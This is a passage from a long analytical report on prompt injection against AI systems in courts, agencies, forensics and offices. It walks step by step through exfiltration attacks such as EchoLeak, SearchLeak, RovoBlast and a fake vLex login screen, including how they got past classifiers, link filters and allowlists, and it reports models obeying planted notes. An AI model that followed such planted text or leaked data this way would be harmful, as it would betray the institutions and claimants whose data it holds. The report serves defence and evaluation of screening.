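The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Three small open models failed in 84 to 90 percent of attempts, GPT-4o in 55.8 percent and a Claude Sonnet model in 10.7 percent. The paper calls the Claude model Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, so a buyer can't tell which version produced the result.

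Even the Claude model accepted a falsified value in 45 percent of attempts, although it almost never obeyed a command to replace its task or break the format. GPT-4o accepted the falsified value every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because it resembles a normal request to correct a wrong value. This explanation fits the results for planted corrections in retrieval collections.

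Suppressing a fact, as the disability applicant did, worked on the Claude model in only 5 percent of attempts. Across all five models, success ranged from 27 percent for maintenance orders to 78 percent for quality inspections. The team also ran 150 tests without planted text but did not check whether the output was correct, so the models may have left out some of the missing facts anyway.

A false value can be harder to notice in a structured record than in a paragraph. An official who reads a written summary may see that a hazard rating does not fit the description of the chemical. A database field contains only the rating, and the next program acts on it with no information about its source. One attack used a supplier's document to try to change a quoted price to one cent. The Claude model recorded the real total of $11,040 and described the attempt in a field for compliance warnings.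 This reduces the risk because the warning stays with the record, but it helps only if the next program displays that field.

### Forensic evidence and false claims without commands

When police examine a suspect's computer, the suspect has written or arranged much of what they read. Breitinger and colleagues built disk images containing planted notes, then examined the images with a small language model connected to Autopsy, a standard forensic program.

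One disk image held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a text file that looked like a report from image-recognition software. According to the file, the earlier classification was out of date and the animals were triceratopses. When asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the model answered no and repeated the file's explanation. The model never saw the photographs because the connection to Autopsy passed only text. An examiner who opened them would have noticed the error at once. When the researchers gave the model a way to view the images, it pointed out that the note contradicted them, but this worked for only one of the two models they tried.

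The note contained both a false claim and an instruction to disregard the old label, so the test cannot show which of them misled the model. The researchers argue that a false claim is enough by itself, but they support this with reasoning rather than a test. In their example, the location data in a photograph has been altered, and the model reads the coordinates correctly, follows no command and still places the suspect in the wrong city. The retrieval experiments provide the missing evidence, because the documents that Zhao and colleagues planted contained only claims and still changed the answers.

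A second note instructed the model to record that the disk image was corrupt and its data unreliable. The model searched for a folder it could write to, found the examiner's working folder and saved the false warning there. The examiner's own software had therefore created a file containing the attacker's words, and a defence lawyer who found it could use it to challenge the evidence. A third note told the model to contact a web address before reporting any results. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the note might be an attack, but the model contacted the address anyway.

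These were single runs with a small local model. In many other attempts, the model never opened the planted file, and larger models were misled by the notes less often. The second and third attacks also worked only if the examiner had given the model tools for writing files and using the network. Police forces that use stronger commercial systems may get better results, but Breitinger and colleagues did not test those systems.

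### Why an official document is more convincing

A reader can discount an applicant's statement that she has no earnings, because she benefits if the agency believes it. The same statement in an agency's case note appears to come from someone with no interest in the outcome. Letterhead, signatures and entries in a court's docket (its list of the filings and rulings in a case) strengthen this impression, because readers assume that an official checked the matter first.

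It used to be reasonable to assume that an official who signed a detailed summary of a file had read the file, because such a summary was hard to write otherwise. With a language model, an official can produce one in seconds and sign it without opening the originals. The signature still identifies who is responsible for the document, but it is weaker evidence that anyone checked the contents. A digital signature can prove that nobody altered the document after signing, but not that the contents were correct when it was signed.

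Models also seem to give extra weight to official-looking sources. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested an older attack that supports its wrong answer with invented experts and institutions. It succeeded in 58, 63 and 33 percent of cases in their three collections, compared with 34, 33 and 14 percent for a plain assertion. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so invented authority may explain only part of the gap.

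Labels showing how credible each source is can help a model resist planted text. The building-regulations thesis cites work by Liang and colleagues in which such labels cut an attack's success rate from 89.2 to 45.7 percent. But if a summary steered by an applicant enters the collection as an agency case note, it gets the agency's label, which makes the problem worse by marking the summary as credible.

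Readers cannot rely on an answer's tone to judge its accuracy either. In the thesis, planted passages lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers that used firm language such as "must" fell by only 4.3 points.

A small error about Microsoft's study shows how an official setting can make a mistake more credible, even without an attack. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a machine-written summary in its incident database, gives the number of companies as over 50. Microsoft's report describes about 50 prompts from 31 companies, so the summary's figure probably comes from the number of prompts. The page says that its text is AI-generated and shouldn't be treated as the OECD's official view. But someone who copies the figure into a briefing will probably attribute it to the OECD and leave out both warnings.

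### Correcting the copies

Suppose a third official opens the bank statements and discovers the wages. If she asks the model for a new summary, it may leave them out again, because the hidden line is still in the PDF. She first has to read the original pages and find out why the wages were missing, then trace where the March note went.

| Where the error now sits | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
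| March case note | Correct it and record what was wrong |
| November review | Reopen the finding that there were no earnings |
| Search index and any descriptions written by a model | Rebuild them from corrected documents |
| Staff members' assistants | Delete any saved memory of the claim |
| Housing office's copy | Send the correction and confirm that the office recalculated the subsidy |
| Letters and payments based on the review | Make a new decision and let the claimant respond |

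Finding every copy is difficult without logs that connect each note to the documents and notes it was based on. If there are eight copies and the agency has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all eight is 43 percent. A missed copy can spread the error again, for instance when the housing office sends its file back the following year.

Adding a correction to the file may not be enough, because the correction must meet the same two conditions as a planted passage. If the software retrieves it for 80 percent of relevant questions and the model then prefers it to the old note 90 percent of the time, 28 percent of the answers may still be wrong. The agency can avoid this by removing the old note from the searchable collection. It should still keep the note in an archive that the model cannot search, because a court or an appeals officer may need to know what officials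 relied on in earlier decisions.

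## How steered assistants leak confidential data

An attacker can also use planted text to take information out of an institution. Once a stranger has read a claimant's diagnosis, the agency cannot undo the disclosure, whereas it can, at least in principle, correct a false case note.

This kind of theft is possible when a model reads untrusted content, has access to confidential data, and can send information out, according to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection".

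### A bidder's email and a rival's prices

Suppose a city's procurement officer has an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the office's shared files and sends routine replies. A bidder emails a question about a tender and adds an instruction to look up the rival bids and include their prices in the reply. When the officer asks the assistant to answer the morning's email, it reads the bidder's message, finds the prices and sends them. The bidder doesn't need to break into the city's systems, because the city has already given the assistant permission to search the files and send replies.

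The theft fails if the city removes any one of the three conditions.

| What the city removes | Why the theft fails | What the officer loses | How the condition can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and documents from outsiders | The instruction never reaches the model | Help with most of her mail | She pastes a bidder's text into the chat |
| Access to confidential data | The model cannot find the prices | Answers based on the office's files | An earlier email in the same mailbox mentions the prices |
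| Every way of sending information out | The prices stay on her screen | Automatic replies, and links or images in answers | She copies the draft into a reply herself |

None of these changes necessarily stops the steering. If the city only removes the assistant's ability to send things, the bidder's email could still slant the summary the officer reads.

An assistant can send information out without an email account, so the ways it can do this are easy to overlook. If its answer includes an image stored on another website, the employee's browser requests the image from that site. The site's owner can read the whole address requested, including any words the model put in it. A link works the same way if the employee clicks it. Willison calls the possible ways to pass data out "almost limitless".

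### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email, and they reported the flaw to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

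1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains only text and looks like ordinary business.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about her work. The retrieval software adds the email to the prompt along with internal documents. The researchers had covered several common office topics in one long email so that it would match many questions.
3. Following the instruction in the email, the model picks the most sensitive information in the prompt and puts it in the address of an image in its answer.
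4. The employee's browser requests the image automatically. The request passes through a Microsoft Teams service and reaches the attacker's server with the information in it.

The attack got past several of Microsoft's protections. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it missed the email because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but these included Teams, which would fetch content from other sites. Copilot normally cites its sources, and the researchers suppressed this with another instruction.

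The researchers could study the classifier, the filter and the list of approved sites until they found a gap in each, then combine the gaps in a single email. If each protection independently stopped 90 percent of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three, but that calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can search for gaps in this way. The protections may be quite effective against someone who copies an old attack but nearly useless against someone with a few weeks to experiment.

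EchoLeak is usually called a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click a link or open an attachment. But she did have to ask Copilot something, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in their case study, *EchoLeak*. The attacker could then obtain only what was in the prompt, such as the retrieved documents and the earlier conversation, so one question would not have exposed her whole mailbox. However, the attacker's email would stay in the mailbox. If Copilot retrieved it for 5 percent of her questions and she asked 20 a day, the attacker would receive data about once a day.

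Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published a notice on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's description, which says that an unauthorised attacker could "disclose information over a network". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and customers did not need to take any action.

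Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and they contrast it with earlier attacks that had led to "no confirmed real-world breaches". But they also report no evidence of exploitation. Although the product was real, the only known theft was the researchers' own test. Researchers had also extracted data from other assistants before, and Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025. Ravia makes a narrower and more defensible claim to novelty, which is that in earlier demonstrations the user had to direct the assistant to the malicious document, or the attacker could take only certain data.

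### Similar flaws in 2026

A year later, the security company Varonis found another leak in the enterprise version of Copilot, described in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attacker's instruction arrived in a link to Microsoft's own website instead of in a document. One click on the link opened Copilot's search page with a query already filled in, which Copilot treated as an instruction. It searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's title into the address of an image. Microsoft's software disabled images in Copilot's answers only once an answer was complete, after the browser had already sent the request for the image. That request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

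Leaking an email's title can be serious if the title contains a login code. Varonis also lists salary information, earnings reports and acquisition plans as data an attacker could have taken, but the attack it describes step by step sends only an email's title.

Both Copilot attacks sent data out through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact, Teams in 2025 and Bing in 2026. Willison had observed that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the data's route out. This is quick and stops the reported attack, but the model can still follow planted instructions and still has access to the data, so the next attacker only needs a different route. Reddy and Gujral say that after EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly also let customers exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work. That keeps out instructions planted in those messages, but an assistant that ignores outside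 mail is less useful.

Rovo, the software company Atlassian's assistant, could be made to leak data through either a link or a document. It searches an organisation's Jira tickets, which track tasks and problems, and its internal documents in Confluence. It can also connect to more than 50 other platforms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, and any of these may supply confidential data, untrusted content or both. Varonis found that one click on a crafted link could make Rovo send company data to an outside server. Atlassian fixed this flaw, known as RovoBlast, on 8 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

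PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for the organisations that buy them, used planted text to get data out of Rovo without a click. Its report, *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, says this worked even when the organisation had switched off web search, because Rovo could still open web addresses with a separate tool. An administrator could reasonably have believed that switching off web search would prevent such leaks. In August, The Hacker News described no fix for this method and advised customers to limit which apps and groups could use Rovo.

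The consumer version of Copilot also had a flaw, which researchers called CoSnitch. They reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026, according to The Hacker News. The researchers did not say that it affected the enterprise product, but it still matters to institutions because employees use personal assistants for work, as many of Brazil's judges do.

| Flaw | Product | Where the instruction was | Status |
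|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Fixed in May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Link | Fixed by June 2026 |
| RovoBlast | Atlassian Rovo | Link | Fixed on 8 July 2026 |
| PromptArmor's attack on Rovo | Atlassian Rovo | Content that Rovo reads | No fix reported in August 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Link | Fixed on 18 August 2026 |

EchoLeak stayed unfixed for about four months after the researchers reported it, and CoSnitch for about eight. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret during that time so that attackers don't learn of it, but this also keeps customers from learning of it. Institutions also can't expect such flaws to stop appearing. Like David C, Google's security team does not expect a final fix for prompt injection, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish,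 2026).

### A counterfeit login screen in a legal assistant

Vincent is a legal research assistant from the publisher vLex, whose customers include eight of the world's ten largest law firms, according to PromptArmor. In December 2025, PromptArmor showed that a planted document could make Vincent display a fake vLex login screen.

In the demonstration, a lawyer uploads a study of case law that she found online. White text at the bottom of a page contains an invented witness quotation with web code in it. She asks Vincent to list the direct quotations in the document, and its list includes the invented one. Her browser then treats the code as part of the vLex page instead of as text, and the attacker's website covers the chat with a copy of the login screen. Anything she types there goes to the attacker.

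Vincent did what the lawyer asked, so training a model to ignore commands in documents might not have prevented the attack. The failure came later, when the software ran part of the answer as code. The attack also did not require the assistant to have access to confidential data, because the user would supply her password herself, and the attacker could then log in and look for the data.

PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* reports that the fake login screen captured credentials that the testers entered, and that code in Vincent's answers could run in the user's browser and read the cookies that keep the user logged in. The company says attackers "could have" gone on to steal data without a click, force downloads, mine cryptocurrency, or take over a user's session and read client files, but it does not report doing any of this. It found no way to run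 code on vLex's servers or to take data from one customer's account through another's.

An earlier version of the post, PromptArmor's *CaseBreak*, lacks that last clarification and announced "remote code execution". Security specialists use the phrase for attacks that run an attacker's program on someone else's machine, and many readers would have assumed the program ran on vLex's servers. The later version describes code running in the user's browser, which is still serious but much more limited.

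vLex changed the product before PromptArmor published. PromptArmor also advised customers to restrict who can see collections of untrusted documents and to forbid uploads from unverified sources on the internet. The first measure is sensible, but the second does little for litigators, who have to read what the other side sends them. And the technique is not confined to vLex. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes a similar attack in which instructions in a shared file or an email lead an assistant to generate a phishing page.

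### What a leak costs a court, a company or an agency

In litigation, the attacker often has a right to put documents into the same case file that holds the secrets. A law firm's folder for a case contains the opponent's exhibits next to privileged material, such as a client's candid letter to her lawyer, which the opponent normally has no right to see. The firm cannot keep untrusted content away from its assistant without leaving out the opponent's side of the case. If a leaked memo states the lowest settlement the client would accept, a judge may order the opponent not to use the memo, but the opponent will still know the figure. Courts also seal some files, for instance to protect a child or an informant, and an attacker may need only an address from such a file.

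Most of the value of a company's confidential data may lie in a few documents, such as a formula, a price list or a plan to buy a competitor. The attacker doesn't need to know which ones, because the EchoLeak instruction left that choice to the model. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company can lose its legal protection through a leak, as well as its lead over competitors. How much an attacker can take depends on the employee's permissions. Copilot can search whatever she can open, including forgotten folders that someone shared with her years ago.

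Public agencies hold personal data that people had little choice about supplying. A caseworker who handles disability claims may be able to open thousands of files, and a steered assistant with that access could expose claimants who have no connection with the attacker. Claimants can't change their medical history after a leak the way a company can change its price list. Even a single leaked record can do harm, for example by giving an abusive former partner someone's new address.

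### Demonstrated flaws and confirmed theft

Most accounts of these flaws come from companies with something to sell. Ravia recommends Aim's own product to readers who ask how to protect themselves, although Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak. Varonis ends its SearchLeak report by offering a product demonstration, and PromptArmor advertises its monitoring service. These companies benefit from alarming readers, and Microsoft has an interest in reassuring them. These interests show more in the adjectives and the lists of possible consequences than in the technical steps, which the affected software's vendor can check and would have reason to dispute.

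Severity scores are a poor guide to harm because the usual system, CVSS, rates a flaw's technical seriousness from 0 to 10 and does not measure whether anyone lost data. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, but the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft labels SearchLeak "critical" in its notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), but scores it only 6.5, partly because the victim has to click. If no click were needed, the same formula would give 7.5.

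Press coverage of SearchLeak was less careful. TechRadar reported that Microsoft had rated it "10/10 critical" and urged readers to patch, although customers had nothing to install. The machine-written entry in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) says the attack directly caused harm. Microsoft's notice, however, lists the vulnerability as not exploited, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a research demonstration with no reports of active exploitation.

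A search of the public web for planted instructions, published by Google in April 2026, found some evidence of real attempts. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched saved copies of websites for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Google said most of what the early searches flagged was harmless, including research papers and articles about prompt injection. The genuine instructions included pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. A small number tried to make an AI system send out data, but Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as saying they saw few advanced attacks. They concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale.

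*Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) says that attackers are running these attacks on working AI systems and stealing data and credentials. It cites the same Google research, along with findings from the security company Forcepoint. The claim goes well beyond what Google found, which was instructions on web pages. Those instructions are evidence of attempts, whether or not any assistant obeyed them. Nearly identical text appears in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Now in Production*, on the website of Kiteworks, a company that sells data security.

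Google's search could still miss the most relevant attacks. It covered public web pages other than social media, so it did not include private email, court filings or files that companies share with each other. An attacker who wants one company's documents would email the instruction, as in EchoLeak, and would have no reason to publish it.

A theft can also leave little evidence for the victim to find. ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used hidden text in an email to make the assistant collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an outside address. It succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request that sent the data came from the service's own computers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or the employer's security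 records.

In such a case, the vendor may be the only party able to tell whether anyone stole data. Microsoft's statements that nobody exploited EchoLeak or SearchLeak are therefore better evidence than a lack of customer complaints, but Microsoft did not explain in its SearchLeak notice how it checked. Aim had a commercial reason to find affected customers, but it could not see Microsoft's records, so its statement that it knew of none adds little.

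## Screening documents before the model reads them

Vendors mostly fixed the leaks in office assistants by closing a route through which data could leave, so planted text could still reach the model. An institution can also screen each document before its text enters the prompt. Brazil's courts have had detailed guidance on how to do this since June 2026.

### The intake rules for Brazil's courts

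The CNJ note on hidden commands came from a study for Proseg-IA, a proposed security programme for the courts' AI systems. On 27 May 2026, two weeks after the Parauapebas ruling, the judiciary's national AI committee gave its technical opinion on the study. The CNJ approved the note on 9 June. Its recommendations to the courts are not binding.

CNJ calls for protection to begin when a document arrives, because filtering the model's output works better against leaks than against manipulation. Software can check the output for passwords or sealed information, which the court knows in advance must not appear, but a slanted summary may contain nothing that such a filter could recognise.

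Suppose the disability applicant's bank statements go through this kind of intake, with the hidden line telling the model to leave out her wages.

1. The software extracts the text along with its appearance and origin: font size, colour, contrast with the background, position, layer, opacity and page number.
2. It separates what a person would normally see from anomalous content, such as tiny letters, white text on white, hidden layers, comments, unusual metadata and text outside the visible page. The hidden line goes into the anomalous group.
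3. It passes the visible text to the model, marked as untrusted data. The model receives the wages but not the command to omit them.
4. It keeps the hidden line, with its page number and the technical reason for removing it, so that a person can review it.

CNJ prefers a separate system for this work, so that the program that writes the summary never handles the raw file. This matters because two programs can extract different text from the same PDF. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found that ChatGPT received some hidden text that a common extraction tool leaves out. If a court screens a petition with one tool and then gives the model the original PDF, the model may receive text that was never screened.

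Courts don't have to do all this at once. CNJ starts with more basic measures, such as logs, human supervision and a written purpose for each system, and leaves secure extraction and the separation of suspicious text for a later stage. According to STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026), the court's technology committee took note of the recommendations in August, which does not mean it adopted them.

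### Why silent deletion is a mistake

CNJ advises against deleting suspicious text without keeping a record, because the passage may matter to an audit, an investigation or the case itself. Matthew Elliott repeatedly hid text in his Connecticut filings. If software had silently removed it each time, the judge would have had no reason to call him to a hearing, and Elliott could have kept trying.

Deleting an attacker's instructions from the court's copy of a document also leaves the other side's software exposed to them. In Parauapebas, warning the employer would have been more useful than cleaning the court's copy.

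The software will also sometimes delete legitimate text. If it removes a paragraph about a claimant's medication because the clinic printed it in pale grey, the summary will omit the medication and nobody will know why. The claimant suffers the same harm as if an attacker had planted a command to omit it. If the software records what it deletes, an official can restore the paragraph, and the agency can count how often this mistake happens.

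Passages saved during screening belong in an archive that the model can't search, because retrieval could otherwise bring a hidden command back into a later prompt. Old case notes that an official has corrected belong there too.

### Rules for hidden text

The simplest screening software applies fixed rules, such as flagging letters that are below a certain size or nearly the same colour as the page. It is cheap, and an official can check why it flagged a document. But it misses instructions written in plainly visible text, as well as hiding methods that no rule covers. Murray warns that attackers are motivated to keep finding new hiding methods.

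A rule that flags all invisible text would flag every searchable scan, because the scan's text layer is invisible. Staff at a court that receives scanned contracts and medical records would soon stop reading the alerts.

Accessible PDFs are harder to screen because they often contain written descriptions of images for people who use screen readers. A blind judge hears these descriptions but a sighted judge never sees them, so whether the text is hidden depends on the reader. A court can't simply exempt the descriptions from screening, because the article by Ramos Neto and his co-authors in CONPEDI's collection lists them among the places where a command can be inserted. It would be safer to label the descriptions, screen their wording and have a person look at anything odd. Filers should not face an accusation of fraud for making a document accessible.

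Ordinary layout can also look suspicious to software. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), a study of PDFs that give people and models different text, reports that columns and tables often made the reading order ambiguous. Academic papers produced many warnings about fonts. The researchers inspected 30 of the high-confidence font warnings and judged them all harmless. Warnings about hidden instructions were rare in the innocent files, so a court could act on these and give the font warnings much less weight.

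### Reading the page afresh

Another method is to convert each page to an image and extract the text from it with text recognition. White letters on a white page then disappear, as they did in Guo's screenshots.

This keeps a hidden command away from the model but does not by itself reveal that there was one. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) warns that a detector that uses only text recognition may miss hidden content inside the file, while one that reads only the embedded text may miss an attack in the image. To record the attempt, the software has to compare the recognized text with the embedded text.

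Murray's tool, PhantomLint, searches a document's extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to a model. It converts only that part of the page to an image, then extracts the words from the image. If words appear in the file's text but not in the image, the tool reports them as hidden. Because it compares the two versions, it doesn't need a separate rule for each way of hiding text. It found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray built to test it, which covered nine hiding methods.

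PhantomLint raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, or about 0.09 percent, all caused by failed text recognition. The conference papers were presumably clean digital files. Court files with faxes, stamps and handwriting would probably cause more of these failures.

The tool's default list contains ten English phrases, several of them about job candidates or peer review, so a Brazilian court would have to write its own list. The tool may miss hidden text that doesn't resemble an instruction, such as the keywords in the CVs from hireEZ or the legal argument in Justice Zanin's case. It could compare every page in full instead, but that would take longer and produce more mismatches to review.

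Reading everything from images also adds errors to files that had none. If text recognition gets 99.5 percent of characters right, a page with 2,000 characters will contain about ten mistakes, and one of them could be a digit in the applicant's wages. Scans need text recognition anyway, but for a digital PDF it is better to keep the original characters and use the image to check them.

### Trained detectors

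A trained detector is usually a small model that has learned from many examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each passage and flags those above a threshold the institution chooses. A detector can find a command in visible text, which the other methods let through. But if it receives only the extracted text, it can't determine whether a command was hidden. It might flag a law review article about prompt injection for the same reason it would flag a petition that contains an injected command.

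*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on three sets of attacks. AgentDojo contains records that an office agent might retrieve, such as emails, calendar entries and bank transactions. τ-bench contains records from customer service at a shop and an airline. BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming questions. To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of the harmless items in the set, then counted the attacks it caught.

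| Detector | Ordinary text wrongly flagged at default setting | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

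A buyer who had seen only the BIPIA results would have chosen PIGuard, which missed 98 percent of the attacks in AgentDojo. The detectors' rankings on the two sets were practically unrelated. Liu attributes this to training. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so it did well on documents in that form. It had also seen most of the attack phrases in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it caught them no more often than phrases it had never seen.

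None of the three sets contains petitions or benefit files, so these percentages don't predict how a detector would perform in a court. A court can get a better estimate by testing detectors on its own filings, with and without planted text.

False alarms also depend on the type of document. At its default setting, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2 percent of business emails but 30.1 percent of AgentDojo's harmless records. PIGuard gave the highest possible attack score to a short message confirming a password change. The detector with the most false alarms flagged 78.5 percent of harmless records in AgentDojo and 93.1 percent in τ-bench.

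Even a low false-alarm rate can add up over a long document. Liu measured false alarms on ordinary passages of 80 to 220 words. A 30-page petition might contain 60 such passages. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, 5.8 percent of harmless petitions will trigger at least one. At 1.1 percent per passage, nearly half will. A court comparing products should therefore ask whether a vendor's rate is per passage or per file.

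Texts about security are especially likely to trigger false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that detectors trained specifically to find prompt injection wrongly flagged 38 and 47 percent of difficult harmless texts of this kind. Two general safety classifiers flagged 15 and 18 percent, but caught far fewer attacks. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because the detectors gave many harmless texts very high attack scores. Courts now produce such texts too. The Parauapebas judgment quotes the command whose use it punishes, and a complaint to the bar might quote it as well.

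Developers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attacks. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) had one model argue that a text was an attack, another argue that it was harmless, and a third decide. (The name refers to this staged trial; the tool was not built for courts.) With one version of the deciding model, the system cleared 74 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 58 percent for a model asked directly for a verdict. But it caught only 74 percent of attacks, compared with 96 percent for the model asked directly.

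Many published defences also became much weaker once attackers adapted to them. Liu used only fixed attacks and chose each threshold on the same harmless items used in the test, so the catch rates in the table are probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker.

### What all three methods miss

| Method | Hidden command | Visible command | Visible false claim | Innocent files likely to suffer |
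|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for hidden text | Finds it if a rule covers the method | Misses it | Misses it | Searchable scans, accessible PDFs, unusual fonts |
| Reading the page afresh | Keeps it from the model; finds it only by comparison | Passes it on | Passes it on | Poor scans, handwriting, small print, accessible PDFs |
| Trained detector | May find it | May find it | Misses it | Texts about prompt injection, routine records, long files |

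None of these methods would stop the disability applicant's letter with the invented test result, or an application that leaves out the good days. Both contain only visible text, so intake would correctly pass them to the model.

An agency should be careful how it labels a file that passes screening. "Checked" or "verified" could lead an official to think that someone had confirmed the contents, when the software may only have established that the file's text matches what appears on the page. "No hidden text found" would be accurate.

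### The STJ's search of six million filings

On 11 November 2026, Veja reported that the STJ had searched almost six million filings for hidden commands. Software flagged 116, and human reviewers confirmed 40. The court informed the judges in charge of those cases.

About 34 percent of the flags were therefore right. The other 76 amount to one unconfirmed flag for every 79,000 filings. The detector that searched hireEZ's CVs wrongly flagged far more, about one CV in 700, yet 86 percent of its flags were right, mainly because hidden text was far more common in the CVs. The CV figures include hidden keywords, so the two searches had slightly different targets.

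If π is the share of filings that contain a hidden command, s the share of those that the software catches, and f its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The 40 confirmed cases imply that π is at least one filing in 150,000. If the STJ had used a detector that caught all 40 but had a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector would also have flagged about 60,000 innocent filings, and only one flag in 1,500 would have been right. At five minutes each, reviewing the flags would have taken 5,000 hours, compared with less than ten hours for the STJ's 116 flags.

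Researchers often treat a false alarm rate of 1 percent as a strict standard. *PVDetector* (2026), for instance, describes using 100 harmless queries to set detectors to at most that rate. A 1 percent rate might suit an office with 200 applications, where it would mean about two false alarms, but not a search of millions of files, where it would mean tens of thousands. A sample of 100 queries is also too small to establish the rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless queries would flag at most one in a sample that size about a fifth of the time.

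The STJ's low number of false alarms does not show that its search found most of the hidden commands. Software that flags only the most obvious cases would also produce few false alarms.

| Share of hidden commands the search caught | Total in the collection | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 44 | About 4 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 10% | 400 | 360 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,960 |

These shares are only examples, and the real share is unknown. Checking a random sample of the unflagged filings would not narrow it down much. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing, one filing in 1,000 could still contain a hidden command, or about 6,000 altogether. The court would learn more by planting known commands in copies of real filings and counting how many the search found. This would test only the ways of hiding text that the testers had thought of, but it would show which of those the software misses.

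### Courts' claims about their filters

Luis Felipe Salomão of the STJ said that all the systems the court uses in its daily work have barriers against this kind of fraud, Veja reports. Both this and the court's claim in May that its safeguards had neutralised the hidden commands may be true, but they are the court's own accounts of its systems.

Some courts ask the model itself to look for attacks. In July 2026, a centre that advises the state courts of Acre, Brazil, endorsed a protocol written by one of the country's federal appeals courts. TJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026) describes the protocol as a set of instructions that a judge or clerk enters at the start of each conversation. The instructions tell the model to treat everything in the case file as data, look for signs of planted commands, warn the user if it finds any, and in serious cases withhold its draft until the user confirms.

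The protocol is free and works with any chatbot, so it may be the only screening available to a judge who uses a private account. But the model has to read the planted text to check it, so the text may steer the check as well as the summary. TJAC recommends the protocol in addition to technical safeguards and human supervision, and gives no figures for how many attacks it catches.

CNJ recommends testing the whole path from document to output, and warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security. The STJ could begin by testing Logos on the 40 confirmed filings, with and without the hidden text, then publish how many summaries changed. Even if none did, 40 filings would be too few to rule out an attack success rate of up to about 7 percent.

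## Limiting what a steered model can do

Some planted instructions will get past any screening, so an institution also has to limit what a model can do once it has read one. Ordinary software can control which files the model opens, where its answers go and which actions it can start. These limits hold even if nobody recognises the attack and the model follows the attacker's text completely.

### Access to one case at a time

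Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, means giving a system only the data and powers that its task requires. The rule is central to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote together. One of them, the American cyber security agency CISA (2026), announced the guidance on 1 May.

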